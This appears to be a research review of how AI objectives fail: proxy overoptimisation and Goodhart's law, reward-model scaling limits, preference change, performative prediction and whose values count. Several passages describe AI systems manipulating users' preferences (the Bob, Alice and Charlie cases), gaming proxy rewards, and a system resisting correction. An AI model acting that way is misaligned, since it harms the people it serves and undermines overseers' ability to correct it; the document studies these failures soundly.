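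An option can get a top score on M because it is good or because M overrates it. Which reason is more common among top scorers depends on the *tails* of the distributions of the goal and of M's error, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Normal distributions have light tails, as with height, where no adult is ten times the average. Power laws have heavy tails, as with wealth, where some people have thousands of times the average. If the error has a much heavier tail than the goal, the very highest scores belong mostly to options that M badly overrates.

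Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish three ways in which a measure can fail:

- **Benign:** among the top options, M hardly separates better from worse, but the average G keeps rising towards its maximum.
- **Weak:** the average G stays below its maximum however far optimisation goes.
- **Strong:** the average G falls to its minimum.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more broadly, for any case in which M and G become negatively correlated among the top options. The two papers cover only a few distributions. The first five rows below come from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who assume that the error is independent of the goal. The last two come from Majka and El-Mhamdi, who drop that assumption.

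| Goal, G | Error, ξ | What happens as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | G rises, then levels off |
| Normal | Normal | G keeps rising, while its correlation with M slowly fades |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | G rises, then falls back to the average of all options |
| Power law | Power law | M tracks G closely if the goal has the heavier tail; the correlation turns negative if the error does |
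| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Log-normal | G rises, falls and rises again (a numerical result, without a proof) |
| Normal | Normal, correlated with G | G keeps rising, provided it varies more than the error |
| Exponential | Power law, tending to be larger when G is low | G falls to its minimum |

So when the error is independent of the goal, the effect of stronger optimisation depends on how heavy the error's upper tail is compared with the goal's. Independence also limits the damage, because a better option always has a better chance of reaching the threshold. The selected options are therefore on average at least as good as options picked at random, though excessive optimisation can still lose everything that moderate optimisation gained.

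Choosing options by M does worse than chance only if M overrates bad options in particular. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the average G falls without limit as optimisation gets stronger, even though the error averages zero and has the same spread at every level of G. This happens because worse options have errors with heavier tails. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's last case, G falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, which reverses the usual rule. If a recommender counts compulsive viewing as enjoyment, its errors may well be related to the goal, and then comparing tails is not enough.

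Measuring the correlation between M and G isn't enough to determine how strictly to select either, because the limit also depends on how the errors are distributed. If the correlation is 0.99 across all options, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors is to select no more strictly than the top 14%, while their formula for normal errors allows selection down to roughly one option in 50 billion.

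El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever it shows. The measure captures the user's real taste correctly but underestimates how fast the habit forms. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal correlate at 0.8, which many teams would accept. Yet the algorithm with the highest measure scores 986 on the goal, while the best candidate scores 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say such a simple model isn't compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how an objective can look sound across all the candidates and fail on the one a company would deploy.

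Averaging several metrics reduces the typical error, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that the average is as heavy-tailed as the worst metric in it. A median is more robust if the metrics' errors are independent, because about half the metrics would have to overrate the same option for the median to overrate it.

### Does optimisation need a limit set in advance?

Maier and colleagues argue from these results that because G is impossible to write down, nobody can know the tail of the error, so nobody can say in advance where more optimisation starts to do harm. For general-purpose AI, the error can grow in any of the many directions the objective leaves open, so they consider the strong regime a plausible default. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, either by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting what the model can represent.

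Maier and colleagues' proofs don't establish that the strong regime is the default. They acknowledge that the proofs cover specific families of distributions, but they also claim that avoiding the strong regime requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal. The first row of the table is a counterexample. The goal there lies between 0 and 1, so it has no tail, while the exponential error has one, yet G only levels off.

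Even if nobody can write G down, a team can learn something about the error by having people judge a sample of outcomes and comparing their judgements with M. But extreme errors are rare, so an ordinary sample contains few of them, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open whether anyone can estimate the tail of the error distribution well enough from the biased samples that are usually available. Maier and colleagues are right that, in general, nobody can predict the turning point before optimisation begins.

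This is a problem for their remedy, because a safety margin is measured from the turning point. If nobody can locate that point, they can't tell whether a given limit leaves a margin or is already past it. The argument is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show where to set the limit.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a formula for how true quality changes with optimisation, under relatively narrow assumptions. It measures optimisation by K, the KL divergence between the outputs of the optimised model and those of its starting version. If developers train a reward model on N comparisons between answers, the gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(K, log N). Once K exceeds log N, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm, so K should grow in line with log N. More data raises this limit slowly. Leaving aside how relevant each comparison is, going from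 a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the limit and raises the achievable gain by about 41%. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, the formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

This limit guards against the effects of having too little data. The theory assumes that quality follows a normal distribution, which has a light tail, and the comparisons come from the same gold model that is later used to score the results. Neither the limit nor extra data can correct for raters with the wrong priorities.

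A cap on distance can also be far too loose in practice. *Better Call Reward* reports that its legal-reasoning model's accuracy was already falling by step 45 of 476, when its KL divergence was only about 0.007. By the end of training, its answers had become 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

### Catching the turn by measuring

A team that can notice the turning point in time doesn't have to predict it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this in two settings. Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, learned to write 1,000-word stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans for AI safety experiments. Each model trained on scores from a copy of itself, and these scores served as M. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, and its scores served as G.

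In both settings, the expert's scores rose and then fell within a few hundred training steps, and the turning point varied considerably between runs. The step count from one run would have been a poor guide to the next, as Maier and colleagues would expect. Ye and Benton instead had the expert grade samples every 50 to 100 steps. When the scores began to drop, they stopped training and used the previous saved version.

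Stopping in time avoided the harm but missed most of the possible improvement. Training directly on the expert's scores, which would be impractical with human experts, raised those scores by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. Training on the weak grader and stopping before further training did harm achieved 8% of that gain for the stories and 39% for the plans.

Ye and Benton then updated the grader, much as the human in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model replaces the objective. Rewriting the grader's instructions with a scoring rubric based on the expert's comments raised the share to about 35% for the stories, but for the plans it did no better than stopping at the turn with the original grader. Retraining the grader on the expert's full written assessments worked much better. It achieved around 80% of the gain for the stories with up to 20 times fewer expert samples than direct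 training, and the whole gain for the plans with 10 times fewer. Graders that learned only from the expert's numerical scores were much less robust, so it was worth collecting the expert's reasons too.

For some methods, a team can find the point where stronger optimisation starts to make results worse before deploying the system. One such method is best-of-n sampling, in which a model generates n answers and delivers the one with the highest proxy score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents HedgeTune, an algorithm that calculates the best n from a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. This works only where someone can supply true scores for answers like those the system will give in use.

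Catching harm by measurement depends on judging results quickly and being able to undo the damage. Ye and Benton could do both, since a language model can grade a story quickly and they could go back to a version saved earlier in training. They checked often partly because further training rarely reversed the decline once it had happened. A video service can also restore last month's recommender, but it can't undo a year of poor sleep for its viewers, and it may need months to detect the harm. This is a good reason to limit how much stronger the recommender gets before the wellbeing results arrive. The limit depends on how slow the measurements are and how much harm people could suffer in the meantime. A team can estimate both without knowing the tail of the error distribution.

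Maier and colleagues are mainly concerned about a system that resists correction, because a later measurement would then be useless. The argument for setting a limit in advance is strongest for such a system. But it also assumes that strongly optimised systems will tend to protect themselves and their goals from human interference, and the proofs about Goodhart's law do not address that assumption.

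## How an objective goes out of date as people and circumstances change

An objective can go out of date while the system stays exactly as it was, because the people it affects change. Suppose a viewer of the invented video service rated long documentaries highly in January but picks short clips in June. An objective based on her January answers now looks wrong, for one of four reasons:

- **Her values changed.** She used to watch in order to learn things, and now she mostly wants to laugh.
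- **Her circumstances changed.** She has a new baby and ten free minutes at a time. Given a whole evening, she would still choose a documentary.
- **Her answers are noisy.** She was tired in June, or the survey happened to list the clips first.
- **The system changed her.** It showed her clips all spring and she got used to them.

Suppose a viewer who used to watch documentaries starts watching clips instead. If her values changed, the objective should usually change too. If only her circumstances changed, the recommender should offer clips for now without concluding that she has lost interest in documentaries. If the change is noise, updating the objective would fit it to chance variation in her choices. And if the recommender caused the change, updating the objective would count the system's own effect as evidence that it serves her well.

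A click on a clip looks the same in all four cases. It may also reflect a fifth, in which people adapt to strategies they meet repeatedly. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates this adaptation from changes in human values. For example, a viewer who likes cartoons as much as ever may skip one because she has learnt that watching it would make the recommender fill her home screen with them.

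Real changes in people's values are common, and so is noise in their answers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that values differ between generations, in ways closely linked to economic security, and that older people give more weight to meaningful relationships. It also reviews evidence that a single answer can be fragile. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than its death rate, even though the probabilities are identical.

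### How much of the change is noise?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how consistently people answer the same moral question. They showed participants pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of child dependents, the years of life a transplant would add, and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six scenarios appeared twice per session, with the patients and features reordered so that participants would not remember them.

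The researchers planned five sessions per person, up to three days apart. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. They changed their answer to the same scenario about 6–20% of the time, depending on the scenario. Answers were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were more evenly split.

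Keswani and colleagues measured two kinds of stability. *Response stability* is the share of times a participant gave their usual answer to a repeated scenario. Someone who saw a scenario ten times and chose the same patient eight times scores 0.8. *Model stability* concerns the participant's apparent priorities. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each session's 60 answers, used the models to predict choices on 10,000 random pairs, and calculated how far two sessions' models agreed beyond chance:

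model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, the score is 0.7. Model stability fell as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

The researchers then split participants at the median on each measure. Of these, 147 people were in the stable half on both measures, 153 were in the unstable half on both, and 104 were stable on only one. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, though that model did worse than the neural network for every group.

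Some of this gap would exist even if nobody's preferences had changed. If a person departs from her usual answer at random 20% of the time, no model can predict her correctly more than 80% of the time. Noise also lowers model stability, because two sets of 60 noisy answers will produce somewhat different models of a person whose priorities are constant. Better evidence of change is that, for participants unstable on both measures, predictions got worse as the number of questions since training grew, in three of the four tests. Constant noise would not produce that pattern, although participants' growing boredom might.

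Participants with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, but the cause is unclear. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are the better guide, or they may have been tired, in which case the earlier ones are. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to collect people's reasons as well.

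The sessions also spanned two weeks at most. A change from one week to the next may reverse a month later, and the slow changes that come with age or parenthood would hardly show up. The 6–20% therefore measures short-term inconsistency, and the study does not estimate how often people's moral views change permanently. The participants were laypeople deciding imaginary cases, so the figures may not apply to doctors, let alone to people choosing what to watch.

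A wellbeing team can separate noise from change more directly by asking the same question twice in one week and again months later. In an invented example, a viewer prefers long films and says so 90% of the time, with each answer varying independently. Two of her answers from the same week will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Her January and June answers will also disagree 18% of the time if her taste stays the same, but 82% of the time if she now prefers clips and says so 90% of the time. Disagreement between answers months apart is therefore evidence of change only if it is more frequent than disagreement within a week. Keswani and colleagues' measure of response stability combines repeats from the same session with repeats from different ones, so it doesn't make this comparison.

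### When a system alters the data that people use to check it

Even a lasting change may be caused by the system itself. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They also list recommendations, which shape people's preferences and thus what they consume.

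The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast to show what retraining does when the model itself causes the change. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time without a forecast, and a forecast above 50% raises that chance by one fifth of the difference. A forecast of 70% raises the true chance to 74%. Retraining gives a forecast of 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%. With repeated retraining, both approach 75%, where the forecast is correct and further retraining changes nothing.

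Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, meaning it is the best model for the data it produces. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes that data from a stable model cannot disprove that the model is optimal. Stability is therefore a poor test of whether a model is good. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases where retraining converges on the worst available model, when each model is judged by its errors on the data it produces.

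A more accurate forecaster isn't necessarily better for people either. With the same coin, heads comes up only 77% of the time after a forecast of 83%. That exaggerated forecast still has a lower average squared error (0.183) than the stable forecast of 75% (0.188), because it makes the coin more predictable. Similarly, a recommender optimized only to predict its viewers can improve its predictions by narrowing their tastes.

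Performativity differs from the failures of stronger optimisation because it changes the viewers, and hence the data, whereas a recommender can exploit errors in M even if its viewers stay the same. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also warns against treating performativity as just another name for Goodhart's law. Performativity is not always harmful. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that the purpose of predicting an illness is often to prevent it, so a prediction that turns out to be false may have served its purpose.

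Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This assumption fits people poorly. After a year of watching clips, for example, a viewer may respond to the same recommender differently than she did at first, so a model of her needs to track how she has changed.

### A model of preferences that the system can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, offer such a model. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard description of a system that acts step by step. At each step the system is in some state s and takes an action a, which leads to a new state and earns a reward. The rule for rewards is fixed. In a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, the rule depends on θ, the person's current state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's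 action can change both the outside world and the person:

(s, θ) → action a → (s′, θ′), with reward R_θ(s, a, s′)

The same event can now earn different rewards depending on which θ is used to evaluate it. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whose AI system can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total for showing him conspiracy theories becomes positive at the third step. Bob would never have wanted this before he was converted, but afterward he always would. This case is what Carroll and colleagues call *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no way of acting is best according to every state of mind the person could reach.

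The mathematics doesn't determine which Bob is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe an influence most people would welcome. For example, Bob might hate his first few piano lessons and then come to love playing, and few people would say that the teacher had wronged him.

Bob's case illustrates a general result that Carroll and colleagues prove for settings with two states of mind, where the system can permanently move a person from one to the other. If the person's average rating after the move can exceed the best possible average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead and maximises the ratings the person gives over time will always make the move.

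Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but introduces others. A system that plans only a short way ahead will choose clickbait, because it raises clicks today and damages the user's trust only later. Planning further ahead may prevent this, which Carroll and colleagues say was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

### Whose wants count: earlier, current, reflective or uninfluenced?

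In an invented case, the video service launches a new recommender that fills every home screen mostly with short clips. At launch, 300 of its 1,000 viewers want mostly clips and the rest want mostly longer programmes. A year later, 700 want mostly clips. The team tests whether at least half of viewers get the format they want. The recommender fails if judged by what viewers wanted at launch (30%) and passes if judged by what they want now (70%). A graph of satisfaction would show a large improvement over the year, although only viewers' wants had changed and the home screen had stayed the same.

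Random noise can't explain a shift this large. If one viewer in ten gave the wrong answer by accident, true shares of 30% and 70% would appear as 34% and 66%. To find out how much the recommender contributed, the team needs a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group that stayed on the old, mixed home screen. If 45% of the holdout now want clips, then 25 of the 40 points came from the recommender and 15 came from elsewhere, perhaps from longer commutes or other apps. The team also gives a sample of viewers a month with each format, shows them how they spent their evenings, and asks which format they would keep, and 55% choose clips.

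| Baseline | Share wanting clips | Result for the recommender | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier wants | 30% | Fails | Holds people to tastes they may have outgrown |
| Current wants | 70% | Passes | Credits the system for changes it caused |
| Wants on reflection | 55% | Passes narrowly | Someone has to choose the conditions for reflection |
| Wants without the new recommender | 45% | Fails narrowly | Treats the alternative as a neutral standard |

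Whichever baseline the team picks, some viewers want the other format, and that disagreement between people is a separate problem from change over time.

A system that serves a person's earlier wants may keep those wants from changing, even though it gains nothing directly by changing an answer it has already recorded. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot goes on encouraging those patterns and may keep him from questioning them. Asking him again later may not help, since the chatbot will have kept his preferences the same.

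A system that acts on someone's earlier wants can also change them for the worse. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that kept acting on that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would be unhappy the whole time.

Judging the system by a person's **current wants** respects the person who lives with the result. It also gives the system a reason to create wants that are easy to satisfy, as with Bob. Judging everything by the person's final view makes this worse, because earlier objections no longer count. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction soothes her worries about health, because that is easier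 than continuing to encourage her. She ends up content with fast food and sincerely approves of what the assistant did.

**Wants on reflection** are closest to what a wellbeing objective is for, since they allow people to learn and change their minds. But it is hard to find a viewpoint that the system hasn't already shaped. Kanwal and Tran propose that a person should still endorse the whole course of events when she looks back at the end. Alice does, so their test would approve her assistant if it were used alone. The video team tries to get a fairer viewpoint by giving viewers a month with each format, but somebody still had to choose the length of the trial and what to show viewers about their evenings. Carroll and colleagues similarly object that choosing any single "correct" set of preferences already requires a moral judgement.

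**What people would want without the system** can sometimes be estimated by experiment, which isolates the system's influence. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which people lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election. They followed the news less, became less polarised and reported higher wellbeing. For many systems, though, the comparison is hard to define. In the invented case, the holdout group still used the old recommender, which also had effects. Their friends watch clips and talk about them, so the new recommender may have influenced the group too.

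Even a perfect measurement of what people would want without the system's influence would not be an ideal standard. A tutor who has no effect on a pupil's interests, for example, has not taught much. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor instead. They also acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people's existing path includes addiction, discrimination or violence.

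Carroll and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a baseline. Their rule allows a system to act, including by influencing a person, only if in every state of mind the person could reach, they would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case only doing nothing qualifies, and the researchers expect the same in many real settings. They compare eight objectives in all and find that each either leads to undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful.

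The baselines are more useful together than separately. In the clips case, comparing current with uninfluenced wants shows that the recommender changed what 25% of viewers wanted, but not whether the change was good for them. Viewers' reflection gives some evidence on that, and 55% is a weak endorsement. If the team had looked only at current wants, it would not have known that the recommender had changed them.

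### Does a fixed objective hold values in place?

A team worried about influence might record people's values once and never update them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, argue that this has a cost of its own, *value lock-in*, where a system that serves people's past values slows their adaptation to a changing world. Their evidence comes from equations and simulations of 1,000 people who each have a personal AI assistant. With the symbols renamed, the core of the model is:

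change in u = α(p − u) + w(e − u)

change in p = λ(u − p)

Here u is the user's values, p is the assistant's picture of those values, and e is the set of values that would work best in present conditions. The user learns from experience at rate w. The assistant updates its picture at rate λ and meanwhile pulls the user back towards it with strength α. If conditions change at a steady speed v, the user trails behind them by

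(v/w)(1 + α/λ)

Without pull from the assistant, the lag is v/w. At the paper's default settings, where α and λ are equal, the assistant's pull doubles the lag. A pull five times as strong makes it six times v/w.

The distance between the user and the assistant's picture of the user is only v/λ, no matter how strong the pull is, so the two can match closely while both fall far behind the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*, because people in the model keep using an assistant that matches them. A check of the objective that compares the system only with its users' current values would pass this assistant the whole time.

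The problem grows if institutions also respond to what people value. If they do so at the same rate w at which people respond to conditions, then by the paper's formula society changes at half the speed outside forces alone would produce, and at a third of that speed when assistants at the default settings pull users back. Tomašev and colleagues call this *double stagnation*.

These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that the assistant can affect its user's values only by pulling them towards the past, and that e is where those values should go. Given both assumptions, a stronger pull could hardly have helped. The basic equations also imply that lock-in is only a delay, because users eventually catch up if conditions stop changing. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish useful change from harmful change. If a society is drifting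 towards weaker protection of human rights, an assistant that holds people to their earlier values may help them.

One of their remedies is for the assistant to update its picture of the user faster. This helps if the assistant only holds people back, but it would make the clip recommender look better and better as it updated to the wants it had created. Carroll and colleagues' model allows for such a system, because the system's actions can move people to wherever the ratings are highest. A team therefore needs evidence about which way its system pushes people before deciding how quickly the objective should follow their wants.

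Tomašev and colleagues also suggest weakening the assistant's influence on the user whenever the user's values fall behind present conditions. To do this, the assistant would have to know e, the values that would serve the user best, which is close to knowing G. They accept that a real system would need proxy signals instead.

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence people and propose limits on that influence. A system should not set people's immediate wants against their deeper values, and people should later endorse the results. It should not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind their preferences, and it should keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. The remaining limit, *bounded influence*, caps how far and how fast preferences may move from a chosen baseline, and it is the easiest to apply to the clips case. If the video service had set a cap of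 ten percentage points relative to the holdout, the 25-point shift would have exceeded it, even though current viewers were satisfied.

Such a cap would have alerted the team without requiring anyone to decide first whether clips are bad for people. But Kanwal and Tran's formula compares average preferences. If the team applied it across all viewers, it would show no influence from a recommender that turned 200 people towards clips and 200 others away from them. The team would have to measure the change in each kind of viewer. Kanwal and Tran present a framework without an experiment, and they leave others to choose the size of the cap, the measure of distance and the baseline.

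These proposals all allow parts of an objective to change at different speeds. Alice asked her assistant to refuse her own later requests. For this to be useful, the assistant has to keep the promise when she gets hungry, without locking her in for ten years whatever she says. When she first asks for this, the assistant could ask how she wants to be able to cancel it. For example, she might have to repeat the cancellation a week later, so that she could end the arrangement if she had really changed her mind and wasn't just hungry that evening.

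## Whose needs the objective is checked against

After a month with each format, 55% of the invented service's viewers chose clips and 45% did not. A team that checks its recommender against "all relevant stakeholders" needs a way to account for that 45%, and for people who never use the service. It has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, who speaks for people who can't take part, and how to reach a conclusion when stakeholders disagree.

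### Drawing up the list

A list of account holders is easy to get but leaves out too many of the people a system affects. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) lists users, content producers, platforms and non-users among those a recommender has to serve at once. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of driving directions, which can send traffic through a quiet neighbourhood and affect residents whether or not they use the app. It explains that designers tend to miss such people because they fix the problems most visible to them, which are often those of their own social circles.

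A team can avoid some of this by starting from the system's effects instead of its users. If autoplay keeps a viewer up until 2 a.m., it also affects her partner, the child she looks after while tired, and the colleagues who cover for her. The team could keep tracing such effects indefinitely. It can reasonably stop once no remaining effect could change its conclusion, but that depends on how it combines the effects, so it has to choose a rule for combining them before it can finish the list.

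Some people on the list can't be consulted directly. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops with organisations such as food pantries and shelters. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) designed its matching algorithm with the charity's stakeholders, except the people who eat the food. The charity had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons, and earlier interviews suggested that they knew little about how the food reached them. Staff at the pantries and shelters spoke for them, and Lee and colleagues planned to look for ways to include clients later. Staff know their clients, but may have their own interests, such as deliveries that are easy to store, so someone should check their answers with at least a few clients.

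### One change, several verdicts

In an invented example, a change to the recommender affects 1,000 people. It raises wellbeing by 1 point for 900 of them, leaves it unchanged for 90, and lowers it by 20 points for the other 10.

| Rule | Result | Verdict on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (900 − 200) / 1,000 = +0.7 | Passes |
| Median | +1 | Passes |
| Majority vote | 900 for, 10 against | Passes |
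| Group that does worst | −20 | Fails |
| Nobody may lose | 10 people lose | Fails |

The mean would stay positive until the ten people lost 90 points each, and the median wouldn't move however much they lost. A team could give losses extra weight, but a lost point would have to count 4.5 times as much as a gained one to bring the weighted mean down to zero. By contrast, the last two rules would block nearly everything, because almost any change to a service with millions of users will make somebody slightly worse off.

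Under a minimum threshold, whether a change passes depends on where people end up. Suppose wellbeing runs from 0 to 100 and the team decides that no change may push anyone below 40. If the ten people started at 75 and lost 20 points, they end at 55 and the change passes. If they started at 50, they end at 30 and it fails, however much everyone else gains. If the team uses rights instead, the result depends on the kind of harm. Perhaps the ten lost 20 points because the home screen showed their families that they had been watching programmes about an illness. If the team recognises a right to privacy, the change fails, even if they lost only two points. Somebody has to set the threshold or choose the rights before the check, ideally before anyone knows which changes they would block.

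The rule also determines how complete the list of stakeholders has to be. If the team overlooks the ten people, the mean rises from +0.7 to about +0.9 and the verdict stays the same. If the rule is to check the group that does worst, overlooking them turns a fail into a pass. They are easy to overlook, because a random sample of 200 of the 1,000 has about an 11% chance of containing none of them, and a survey of viewers will miss them if they aren't viewers.

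If the team does find those ten people, it may not have to choose between the rules. If the harm comes from their own home screens, the team can leave them on the old recommender, so that 900 people gain and nobody loses.

### What a technical diagnosis leaves out

The tests for a wrong objective compared M with a single G. In the example, G rises for most people and falls for a few, so whether M is misspecified depends on whose G the team uses. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, makes this part of the definition of misalignment. The account borrows from economics, where a principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent), who may not act in the principal's interest. Company owners have this problem with managers. LaCroix treats the AI system as the agent and locates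 misalignment along three axes:

- **Objectives:** the system maximises a poor proxy for what the principal wants.
- **Information:** the principal can't observe, verify or predict what the system does.
- **Principals:** the system serves one group of people at another's expense.

LaCroix gives predictive policing as an example in which all of these occur together. The system is supposed to reduce crime, but it learns from arrest records, which reflect where police have been more than where crime happens. It sends more police to areas that are already heavily policed, they make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. Residents of these areas suffer most from the error and have the least access to ways of correcting it.

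An engineer could replace the arrest records with a better proxy and still leave the residents with no say over what the system is for. The account adds to a technical diagnosis the possibility that an objective matches exactly what the company or police department wants and is still wrong for other people. Better proxies address the objectives axis, audits and incident reports address the information axis, and giving affected people a say addresses the principals axis. Progress on one axis can make another worse, since a single objective becomes harder to write as more people have a say in it.

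LaCroix also claims that nobody can measure the degree of misalignment for complex objectives, even in principle, because a reliable measure could be used to build a better objective. This goes too far, because a measure can reveal a fault without capturing everything that matters to every group. In Ye and Benton's experiments, for example, expert assessments showed when training had begun to do harm and then helped to improve the objective.

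### Should experts decide what wellbeing is?

Even with a complete list and an agreed rule, the team still has to decide what a point of wellbeing measures. In public policy, economists and psychologists usually choose the measure, such as life satisfaction. They estimate how much each policy would raise it per pound spent and advise governments to fund the policies with the highest returns. Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues (2022), in *Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy*, call this the social planner perspective and argue against making it the default.

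Fabian and colleagues object mainly that technical training doesn't entitle experts to choose the measure for everyone else. What makes a life go well is partly a question of values, so choosing the measure means making a value judgement on other people's behalf. People also know things about their own lives that the experts don't. As an example, Fabian and colleagues cite psychologists who claimed that cigarette taxes can make smokers happier but didn't suggest asking smokers what they thought.

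They also doubt that expert measures are as reliable as their supporters claim. A standard questionnaire can miss what matters locally. When indigenous groups helped to design a wellbeing measure, they emphasised the quality of recent fishing at local water holes. People may also use the same scale differently. American and Danish respondents reported different levels of satisfaction with their finances, but the difference disappeared when researchers anchored the answers to shared examples. If a point means different things to different people, the mean of +0.7 in the example isn't meaningful.

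One of their cases supports both sides. A participant in a project on financial hardship objected to life-satisfaction scales because she had once thought the domestic abuse she suffered was normal and nothing to be dissatisfied about. The scale would have missed the abuse, and asking her at the time what she needed might have missed it too. An expert's list that included physical safety would have covered it.

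Expert measures have other advantages. A survey with a proper sample includes people who would never come to a meeting, and a common measure lets voters compare what different policies achieved. Experts can also show that a popular idea doesn't work. For example, a randomised trial found that "scared straight" programmes increased crime among delinquent youths, though many people had believed they reduced it.

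That trial settled what the programme did to crime without having to settle whether less crime is a good thing. Separating these questions makes much of the dispute easier to resolve. The people affected have the better claim to say what should count, and researchers are better placed to find out whether a change brings it about. Fabian and colleagues take a similar position and recommend *coproduction*, in which citizens, practitioners and academics design the measures together and share power over the result. In one such project, staff from the UK anti-poverty charity Turn2us pointed out that a long questionnaire would put off people in desperate need of help.

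They would still leave some work, such as national statistics, to experts. They consider participation most worthwhile when a decision is local, has serious consequences, or sets some people's interests against others'.

### Letting models of people vote

The food-rescue project involved stakeholders in a real allocation problem. On a busy day, each dispatcher at 412 Food Rescue matched more than 100 donations by hand, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers driving time but favours wealthier areas, where donors are often located. Somebody had to decide how much extra driving was worthwhile to reach people in greater need.

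Lee and colleagues had each participant build a model of their own judgement. Participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, described by eight factors such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. They could also write explicit scoring rules, and then chose whichever model represented them better. For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the *Borda rule* combines the rankings. With m possible recipients, first place earns m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and so on down to zero. The recipient with the most points ranks first overall.

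The answers depended on how the researchers asked. *WeBuildAI* describes a staff member who emphasised travel time when she compared pairs, but income and poverty when she wrote rules. She chose the model built from her comparisons, which she considered closer to what mattered in practice.

Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. On average they gave 46% to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Three employees of the organisation that runs the system therefore held nearly half the voting power. Thirteen of the 15 participants who answered this question gave staff the largest share, because staff knew the whole operation. That is a reasonable argument, but the participants had volunteered for the charity's research project, so they probably trusted the charity more than people it has let down would.

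When Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without making donations travel farther. Participants said that having a say made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust. A test on past records can't show whether the people who eat the food would be better off.

One volunteer trusted the charity less because she saw that its staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, the factors that mattered most to her. She still thought the algorithm was fair. The software shows the dispatcher how each stakeholder group ranked each of the top twelve recipients, so the dispatcher can see disagreements like this one, which a single combined score would hide. The dispatcher then makes the final choice.

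### What social choice theory says about combining views

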